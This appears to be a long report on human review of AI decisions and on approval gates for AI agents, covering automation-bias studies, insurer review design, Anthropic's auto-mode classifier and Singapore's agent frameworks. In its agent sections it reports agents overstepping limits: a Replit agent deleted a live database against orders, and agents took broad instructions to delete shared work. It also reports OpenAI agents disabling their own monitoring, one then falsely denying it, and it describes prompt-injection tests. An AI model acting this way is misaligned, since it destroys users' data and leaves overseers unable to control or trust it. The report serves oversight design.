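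In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When the AI was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer usually kept it unless they thought one of the AI's sources supported the wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting citations at random, so the errors with convincing sources may also have been harder to spot. But a reviewer at an insurer will face the same kind of error, such as a refusal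 that cites a real page of the patient's file and misreads it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across an important cutoff to the AI's side. The switch was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on that measure.

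Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

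Some groups defer to AI less readily than others. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who mostly kept to their own judgment instead of relying on AI. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in someone else's experiment.

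Another reason for caution is that errors were much more common in these experiments than they are in the insurer's system. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed group and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms, while the insurer's system is wrong in 4% of cases. Reviewers who encounter an error only once in 25 files may be less alert than people who encounter one every few minutes.

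### Can a review requirement do harm?

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that such policies can do more harm than good. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, yet the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad tool, assign a caseworker to oversee it and point to the caseworker when anyone complains. The vendor and the agency then escape blame, and the caseworker may be held responsible for errors they had little power to prevent.

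One can reply that this is an objection to bad review. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted nearly all the wrong answers that lacked apparent support, so people can catch some kinds of error. Changes to the process can also improve results, as a trial described later in this section shows. Green's own proposal allows for effective review. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

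The reply is sound, but it helps only organisations that have such evidence. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate is in the position Green describes, however conscientious its reviewers are. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU should require each high-risk use to be tested for whether people follow good advice and correct bad advice. It adds that the law should allow for the possibility that human oversight won't always work. If a test shows that oversight doesn't work, the organisation has to improve the system, restrict what it decides, or stop using it.

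### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed, which made their review mainly a formality. According to ProPublica, a computer checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one for which Cigna would pay for the test billed. When it wasn't, a doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 30,000 hours at the invented insurer's six minutes each.

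One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few patients would have got that far, as Cigna estimated that 5% would appeal.

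Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says the process, PxDx, only matches codes and involves no AI. PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically. The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. When ProPublica asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company said that description was incorrect.

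This answer is partly persuasive. Many mismatches are probably clerical mistakes, and a doctor's time is expensive compared with a $350 bill. Given the invented insurer's costs and reviewers, reviewing each such refusal would pay for itself only if more than about 8.7% of them were wrong. If the real rate were lower, an insurer could make a reasonable case for refusing automatically where the law allowed it, as long as it said so openly and corrected mistakes quickly.

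But van Terheyden's letter said that the test was not medically necessary, and it carried a medical director's signature. If ProPublica's account is right, no doctor had made that judgment, and the signature made a code match look like one. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Even without a bonus attached, that count gives a doctor no reason to open a file.

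### Design steps with experimental evidence

Reviewers can judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide first. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* all decided first, and some still abandoned correct answers.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. In the trial, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

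But the AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors who deferred to it usually did better. An approval gate is meant to catch the cases where deferring is a mistake. Even in this trial, seeing the AI's analysis second lowered doctors' scores on the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised them in 36%.

The trial also exposed a flaw in how people often ask for a second opinion. An AI that has read the reviewer's opinion may simply repeat it. When the AI went second and could see the doctor's answer, it listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first.

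For serious decisions, the insurer should therefore have the doctor read the medical record and write down how many days of care the patient needs. The screen should show the system's proposal only after that, and the system must produce the proposal without seeing the doctor's figure. If the two differ, the doctor looks again and can change the figure, but the record keeps both. For simple requests, this may not be worth the extra time.

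**Showing evidence.** A confidence score can help a reviewer judge how much to worry, but not what to look for. Explanations don't reliably help either. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to the results. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but other features of the experiments could explain this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't undo the harm.

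*Trusting the Tool* cites research that likely explains the mixed results. Explanations reduce reliance on bad advice when they make checking the answer much easier than working it out from scratch. A paragraph arguing that a patient can go home is hard to check, but a reviewer can open a link to the physiotherapist's note from Tuesday in seconds and see whether it supports the system's claim.

The reviewer also needs evidence beyond what the system selected, including the whole medical file and the insurer's coverage rules, and a way to call the hospital about missing pages.

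A warning about the particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors in which researchers again put errors into three of six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a coloured light with an accuracy rating from three other AI models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light could also be green for a wrong answer if the other models share the mistake, and that might make doctors more likely to accept it.

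**Allowing enough time.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often pathologists switched to a wrong answer (about 7%), but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The researchers had too little usable data for a formal test, so this is only suggestive. Doctors had about 12 minutes per case in the Pakistani trial and took 10 or 11 in Everett and colleagues' trial. The insurer's six minutes may be enough for a scan request but looks short for a decision to end nursing care.

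A second reader could raise the catch rate from 60% to about 84%, but, as with biometric matches, only if the two readers don't make the same mistakes. They should therefore work separately, and the second should not see the first one's verdict. If either reader can overrule the system alone, the false override rate also doubles, to about 2%. That is acceptable for refusals of nursing care, because paying for care a patient didn't need is usually less harmful than wrongly refusing care.

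The MASAI breast-screening trial, which used two radiologists only for the highest-risk mammograms, supports using second readers selectively.

### Design steps that are only plausible

The experiments above didn't test whether reviewers catch more errors when they can refuse without penalty, when they rotate between tasks, or when they must record reasons. There are good arguments for all three, but an organisation that adopts them should measure the effect itself.

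A reviewer who is penalized for disagreeing with the system has a reason not to look for errors. The penalty can be a threat of discipline, which former staff targets for nH Predict allegedly carried, but it can also be small and unintended. If accepting the system's output takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute form, a reviewer with a queue to clear will be tempted to accept. The insurer should make both choices take about the same effort, leave agreement with the system out of performance reviews, and never make up lost time by shortening the next review.

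Rotating reviewers might reduce boredom. Someone who has approved hundreds of similar files may stop reading them, much as people click through repeated permission prompts. The insurer could limit each session to two hours and move reviewers between kinds of request. It should also assign files at random, because reviewers' results are comparable only if they get similar cases. Frequent rotation sacrifices some expertise, since a doctor who spends months on nursing-care requests learns things a newcomer doesn't know. Moving people between tasks within a day avoids most of that loss.

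A recorded reason should name the fact that decided the case, such as "cannot climb stairs, lives on third floor, physiotherapy note of 4 May". A reviewer has to open the file to write that, and a patient or a court can check it later. "Reviewed and agreed" is almost useless because it gives them no fact to check. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, so the insurer should require them for both. At one minute each, reasons for all 10,000 requests would take another 167 hours a month, which is an argument for requiring them only for refusals and other serious decisions.

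### How many reviewers the work needs

If each reviewer spends 125 hours a month reading files, the insurer needs eight full-time staff to cover 1,000 hours of review a month. The earlier estimate of six or seven was based on all paid hours, including holidays, sick leave, training and breaks.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 requests, six minutes each | 1,000 | 8 |
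| All 10,000 requests, ten minutes each | 1,667 | 14 |
| The 2,000 riskier requests at 12 minutes each, and a random 500 of the others at six | 450 | 4 |

The last arrangement needs half the staff of the first and gives reviewers twice as long on the hardest cases. It depends on the confidence score still separating risky requests from safe ones, and the random sample is used to check that.

Eight reviewers have no spare time. If 12,000 requests arrive in a busy month, reviewers will have only five minutes for each unless some requests wait. The insurer should decide beforehand which ones can wait and who may authorise overtime. Otherwise reviewers will read faster, and the monthly report will still show that they reviewed every request. If 500 serious decisions need a second reading, that adds another 50 hours.

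### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the cases they review. The insurer starts with closed cases in which independent doctors have agreed on the right answer. It changes the system's proposal to a realistic wrong one, disguises the patient's identity and puts the file in the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that the insurer does this, but not which files it has altered. The software must block every planted decision after the review so that none can affect a real patient.

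Suppose the insurer plants 100 errors and reviewers find 60. The observed catch rate is 60%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. At the usual loss of $2,000, review is worth its cost only if the catch rate is above about 43%, so even the bottom of that range is good enough. A smaller test might not settle the matter:

| Planted errors | Found | Plausible catch rate | Net gain from each review |
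|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | From a $3 loss to a $28 gain |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | A gain of $6 to $21 |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | A gain of $10 to $18 |

With eight reviewers, 100 planted errors come to 12 or 13 each. A reviewer who finds 7 of 12 could have a true catch rate from about 32% to 81%. The insurer can't fairly rank individuals on one month's results, and reviewers who fear a ranking may start hunting for planted files instead of reading all of them properly. The insurer would do better to look at which kinds of error most reviewers miss. If they miss 15 of the 20 errors in which the system overlooked that the patient lives alone, that fact is probably hard to find on the screen.

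Reviewers may find planted errors easier to catch than the system's own, so the best errors to plant are mistakes the system has made. The insurer can also check the result by having doctors slowly re-read some of the files reviewers approved, though this takes far more work. Reviewers let through 160 errors a month among the 9,664 decisions they leave unchanged, so a random sample of 600 of those decisions would contain only about ten errors.

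The insurer must also measure the false override rate. If each false override loses $2,000, a rise in the rate from 1% to just over 1.7% would cancel the whole gain from review. Every false override is among the 336 decisions that reviewers change each month. A second doctor could check all 336 in 56 hours, at ten minutes each, and restore the 96 that were right before the change.

### Why the override rate is hard to interpret

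Many organisations track how often reviewers overrule the system, since the software records it anyway. The figure can't show by itself whether review works. Suppose two insurers each decide 10,000 requests a month, and that their reviewers never overrule a correct decision:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 450 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Decisions overruled | 90 | 90 |
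| Errors that take effect | 10 | 360 |

Both insurers have an override rate of 0.9%, but the first has a good system and attentive reviewers, while the second has a poor system and reviewers who miss most of its mistakes. Planting errors would reveal the difference, because reviewers would find about 90 of 100 at the first insurer and about 20 at the second.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers at the invented insurer overruled 3.4% of decisions in January and 1% in June, the new version might be better, or the reviewers might have grown used to trusting it. A high rate can come from a bad system or from reviewers who distrust a good one. An override rate close to zero over thousands of varied decisions should prompt a test with planted errors. Managers shouldn't set a quota for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by overruling decisions that were right.

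## Approving the actions of AI agents

A reviewer checking a refusal at the invented insurer has one patient, one file and one decision to consider. An AI agent uses other software to read files, run commands, change records and send messages, and a single task can take hundreds of steps. The person supervising it usually sees a request to allow the next step, often with little sign of what the step is for.

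Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 steps. One mistake can also cause others. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

Steps that look harmless individually can also do harm together. Suppose an agent in the insurer's finance department updates a supplier's bank details, marks an invoice as checked and releases the payment. Each step is routine, but if the new bank details came from a fraudster's email, together they send the fraudster money. After an incident with a model that can work on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and rebuilt its safety system to monitor whole sequences of actions.

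The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its freedom to plan. An agent that can only read a database can't alter it, however freely it plans, while one that controls a computer and web browser can do almost anything a person could do with them.

### When an instruction passes for permission

People give agents short instructions that leave a lot unsaid. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

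Even a clear instruction may not stop an agent from acting. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones and offer a mode in which the agent could only plan.

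Lemkin had told the agent it no longer had authority to act, but its access rights still allowed the deletion. Replit responded by changing those rights. IMDA gives similar advice for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" restrictions that exist only in its instructions. A company that wants to freeze a database should therefore remove the agent's permission to write to it.

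In October 2026, OpenAI reported that in two cases its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Someone who gives an agent a routine instruction is unlikely to add that monitoring must stay on, so before agents start work, the organisation should deny them the power to change their own monitoring, logs or permissions. An agent may also falsely deny what it did, which is a good reason to keep a record of its actions that it can't edit, and to check that record instead of asking the agent.

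### Approving actions, plans or limits

A person can approve each action, approve a plan for the whole task, or set limits within which the agent is free.

| What the person approves | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | A few serious steps that are hard to undo | People stop reading if requests come too often |
| A plan | Tasks with steps that someone can foresee | The agent may depart from the plan when a step fails |
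| Limits | Many small actions that people can reverse | Harm can build up inside the limits |

IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files freely but needs approval to change them. That approval lasts for one session. If a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier, the software can ask again.

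A plan shows the purpose of an agent's steps, which a request to approve a single command may not. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before they approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. These figures suggest that people read the plans, but they don't prove that people catch more errors in them, because a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste.

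Approval of a plan should cover only the steps listed in it. If the plan is to copy customer records to a new system and the copy fails, the agent might decide to delete the old records and start again. The software should stop the agent before it deletes anything and ask for approval of a revised plan.

IMDA advises giving an agent only the access its task requires, ideally for a limited time, and never more than the person it acts for has. At a private bank owned by Singapore's OCBC, agents extract figures from customers' documents and draft memos on where the customers' wealth came from. The agents start work only when a set procedure triggers them, and they can't decide whether to accept a customer.

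Limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. If an insurer lets an agent make payments below $1,000 without approval, the agent could pay out $90,000 in 100 payments of $900. A daily maximum of $5,000 would stop it before the sixth payment of the day.

One task can use all three kinds of approval. The insurer could set an agent's access and spending limits at the release gate, since they are part of the version being released. An employee could then approve the plan for a particular purchase, and a manager could approve the payment. This applies the reasoning behind risk tiers to the steps of a single task.

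### What an approval request should contain

An approver needs to know exactly what will happen and why. The request should include the action, its target, the evidence and the expected effect. It should also identify the approver and expire after a set time. A separate process should carry out the action, and only after approval.

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so an agent can't alter a payment afterwards. It describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. Companies have long applied this rule to employees, and an agent with access to every finance system could undo it.

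Suppose the invented insurer buys wheelchairs from a new supplier, and its agent prepares the first payment:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and target | Pay $50,000 once to Northfield Mobility, at the full account number shown, for invoice 2093 |
| Evidence | The signed order, the delivery note, the invoice and a note of the call that confirmed the account |
| Expected effect | The money leaves today, and the bank may be unable to recover it |
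| Warning | The insurer has never paid this supplier before |
| Approver | A named finance manager who did not order the wheelchairs |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. tomorrow, or immediately if any detail changes |
| Execution | A payment service that the agent can't control |

The payment then goes through five steps:

1. The agent compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and drafts a record for the new supplier.
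2. An employee phones the supplier to confirm the bank account, using the number in the signed contract.
3. The approval software fills in the request from the insurer's own records and links to each document.
4. The manager opens the documents and approves or refuses the payment.
5. The payment service checks that every detail matches the approval, pays once and records the result.

Suppose an email with "updated bank details" arrives after the manager has approved the payment, and the agent changes the supplier's record. The account no longer matches the one the manager approved, so the payment service refuses to pay and sends the manager a new approval request. If the approval had covered only "pay invoice 2093", the money would have gone to an account the manager never saw.

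The call in the second step matters because a careful fraudster can make the invoice and the email agree. The phone number has to come from the contract, since a fraudulent invoice may list the fraudster's own number. If the call and the manager's review take 20 minutes together, they cost about $33 at the insurer's rates, which is worthwhile if they stop at least one wrong payment in every 1,500 payments of this size.

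IMDA recommends keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, since few people will read a long log. For high-risk actions, it suggests that approvers write down a reason before they approve or reject the action. If the approver can't be reached, the software should refuse the action by default.

An approval request should show the exact command or payment beside the agent's explanation. CodeBuddy translates complicated commands into plain language, which helps people who can't easily read them, but the translation could be wrong. IMDA also warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not be the real explanation for what it does.

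### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, the messages that ask a user to allow an action. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Such a high rate could be reasonable, because most commands are safe. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

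To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

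| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have caught only six more dangerous commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

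The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. Even so, the fall during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it is consistent with other experiments on automation bias.

Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with this automated check, which it calls auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Auto mode sorts actions in three steps:

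- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead.
- Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them.
- For most other actions, an AI model acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow them. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

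Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about one in 250. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier misread vague instructions in the same way as the agents it was meant to check. A better classifier may reduce these errors, and users can also help by specifying what the agent may delete or overwrite.

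Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Anthropic commissioned outside testers at Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. They ran each scenario ten times, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Since repeated runs of one scenario count as a single case, the result rules out only success rates above about 4%. It is also weak evidence that auto mode itself stops attacks, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission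 checks switched off.

Auto mode is a decision gate without sign-off, because no named person approves the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This division of work is sensible as long as reviewers get few enough requests to read each one. An organisation can check whether reviewers read each request by planting a dangerous one that the software will never carry out, as the researchers did.

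### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore has published two of the most detailed official approaches to agents. On 22 January 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for any organisation that uses agents, and it has four parts:

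- Assess the risks and limit what the agent can do before anyone builds it.
- Make people accountable, with approval at important points and a clear division of duties between managers, developers, security staff and users.
- Build technical controls, test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it.
- Tell users what the agent can do and what they are responsible for, and train them.

The IMDA framework calls for each agent to have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If 30 agents shared one employee's login, an insurer couldn't tell from its records which one had changed a supplier's account.

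IMDA suggests checking whether approval still works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. The revised version gives these measures more attention. Rejection rates are as hard to interpret here as at an insurer, and a simple request may need only a quick response, so planted requests remain the better test.

The other framework is for finance. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR places a check between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for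 AI Agents* describes its four components:

- **Agent identity** confirms that a registered agent is proposing the action.
- **The controls repository** holds the rules that apply, taken from the law, the institution's policies, the terms of its products and the customer's instructions.
- **The disposition engine** compares the proposed action with those rules and decides what happens to it.
- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

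The disposition engine has four possible outcomes. A bank might use them like this:

| Outcome | Proposed payment |
|---|---|
| Execute automatically | The usual $200 monthly subscription, within a limit the bank has set |
| Observe: allow it but flag it for monitoring | A regular supplier's bill that is slightly higher than usual |
| Escalate to a person | The first payment of $50,000 to a new supplier |
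| Deny | Any payment from an agent that the bank hasn't registered |

This is a stricter form of escalation, because the agent has to declare every action that the framework covers, including those no person will see. But the engine's decisions depend on the bank's rules, so if no rule covers running totals, it could approve 100 small payments one after another.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. A bank can build its agents to produce a record before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of other systems to intercept requests from agents it already has. The gateway doesn't depend on agents to report their own actions, but it may have less information about the reason for an action, and it protects only the systems that agents can't reach by another route.

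Banks in Singapore don't have to follow SAFR. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. But it does give banks a concrete design to work from. US regulators haven't offered one, since their new guidance on models leaves out agents.

Companies have already applied SAFR to routine payments within preset limits, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Keeping those limits up to date may be harder than enforcing them. In The Business Times, Wei You Pan recalls asking an executive of an international bank whether the bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances change. The executive found the question hard and thought it needed more study. Until banks can make such changes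 immediately, someone needs the authority to suspend an agent's mandate quickly, for example when a supplier reports that criminals have taken over its email.

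## Planning a deployment in stages

Nobody can know before launch exactly how much authority an AI system can safely have. Staging a deployment lets an organisation find out while mistakes do little harm. The system begins with no effect on anyone and gets more authority each time it meets a promotion criterion. Utah's scheme for renewing prescriptions and driverless taxi services also use stages. A typical plan has five:

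| Stage | What it can reveal for the first time | Who may suffer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Whether the version gets known cases right | Nobody, if the records stay private |
| Silent trial | Whether it copes with current cases and live data | Nobody directly, though people may miss a benefit |
| Approval of every decision | Whether reviewers catch its errors, and how long people wait | People whose errors the reviewers miss, or whose correct decisions they spoil |
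| Automatic effect, full review afterwards | How people outside the organisation respond to instant decisions, and whether staff can repair the errors | Anyone who gets a wrong decision, at least until a reviewer finds it |
| Automatic effect, sampled review | Whether a sample is enough to notice slow changes | People with wrong decisions that nobody reads |

A system can stay at any stage permanently, and different kinds of decision can stop at different stages. Oxipit's *AI autonomy in medical imaging* describes a plan for software that reads chest X-rays, starting with three weeks to three months of tests on a hospital's past images. In Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, staff then monitor the software's reports on new patients, and eventually it reports alone, but only on X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. Even for this limited step, *Autonomous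 reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* finds that Britain has no framework for who is responsible for an error.

### What silent trials find

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that reads doctors' notes about cancer patients at a Boston hospital group. It looks for six side effects, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs, of drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. On 263 past notes, it detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses side effects or reports ones that aren't there.

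For three months in 2025, the researchers ran the system silently on 884 new notes. The score fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. These live scores also cover how well the system identified the doctor's view of the cause and the doctor's level of certainty, but it had scored at least 0.92 on both in the past notes. Its severity grades matched a human reviewer's in only 62% of the new notes.

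Gallifant and colleagues think the drop came from newer note templates, a wider range of patients and different writing habits. They had tuned the system's instructions on just 26 notes, all from patients with lung inflammation. Because the trial was silent, they found the problem before the system could influence anyone's treatment.

Silent trials can also expose technical faults unrelated to the patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past cases but 0.50 in a silent trial, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG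 files and was now getting PNG files. After the researchers converted the files, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a second silent trial on new patients confirmed the repair with an AUROC above 0.90.

A silent trial needs reliable answers to compare with the system's outputs, and staff decisions may not be reliable enough. *GoniOwl* is software that checks the position of samples in X-ray research equipment to prevent collisions. In a seven-month silent run, operators' confirmations were right 96% of the time, and some of their mistakes were due to lapses in concentration. The software was right 99% of the time and returned "undetermined" for the rest. If the developers had assumed the operators were always right, they would have counted some of the software's correct answers as errors.

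They saved every case where the software disagreed with the operator or with an older method, so that they could test later versions on the same cases. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses cases where the software and its comparison gave the same wrong answer, so testers should also check a random sample of agreements. Many trials do less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that far more reported technical scores than reported checking outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients.

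The length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how long it takes to appear, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out. If a system predicts which patients will return to hospital within 60 days, a one-month trial ends before anyone can tell whether the predictions were right.

### When people start using the outputs

A silent trial can measure how many warnings a system would raise, but not how people would respond to them. Gallifant and colleagues tested this separately in a randomised study of 17 research staff who reviewed 20 notes. With the system's help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. Staff graded all six side effects correctly in 25.9% of notes, compared with 19.4% without help.

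They also agreed with one another much more often. They may all have been reading the notes better, or all accepting the same suggestions, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly warns about high agreement between staff and a system's risk scores, so the approval stage needs planted errors.

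*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that hospitals at this stage study overrides, automation bias, how often the model declines to answer, and unintended effects on clinical work. The recommendation cites DECIDE-AI, a reporting standard for early clinical studies of AI.

Some effects appear only when decisions apply before anyone reviews them. If doctors notice that an insurer instantly approves requests containing a certain phrase, they may start using it more. A silent trial could not reveal this, because nobody outside the organisation sees the decisions. If the organisation at first reviews every file after the decision, it has a chance to notice such changes.

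### Writing promotion criteria

Suppose the invented insurer wants its system to approve scans. It receives 2,000 scan requests a month. The system would approve about 1,500 and pass the others to a doctor, and it would never refuse one. Before the silent trial, the insurer writes down what the version must achieve to leave it:

| Criterion | What the insurer requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Independent doctors check 1,000 of the system's proposed approvals, chosen at random | A small sample can't show that the error rate is low enough |
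| Time | Two full months | The system could reach 1,000 cases in three weeks and miss the busy end of the month |
| Error limit | 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of approvals are wrong | The observed rate alone may be lucky |
| Serious events | No urgent request waits more than 72 hours because the system misread it | A good average could hide it |
| Groups | For each group named in advance, 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong | A group that misses the limit stays with human reviewers |
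| Decision | The medical director signs or refuses, and may refuse even if the version meets every other criterion | Someone may notice a danger that the criteria left out |

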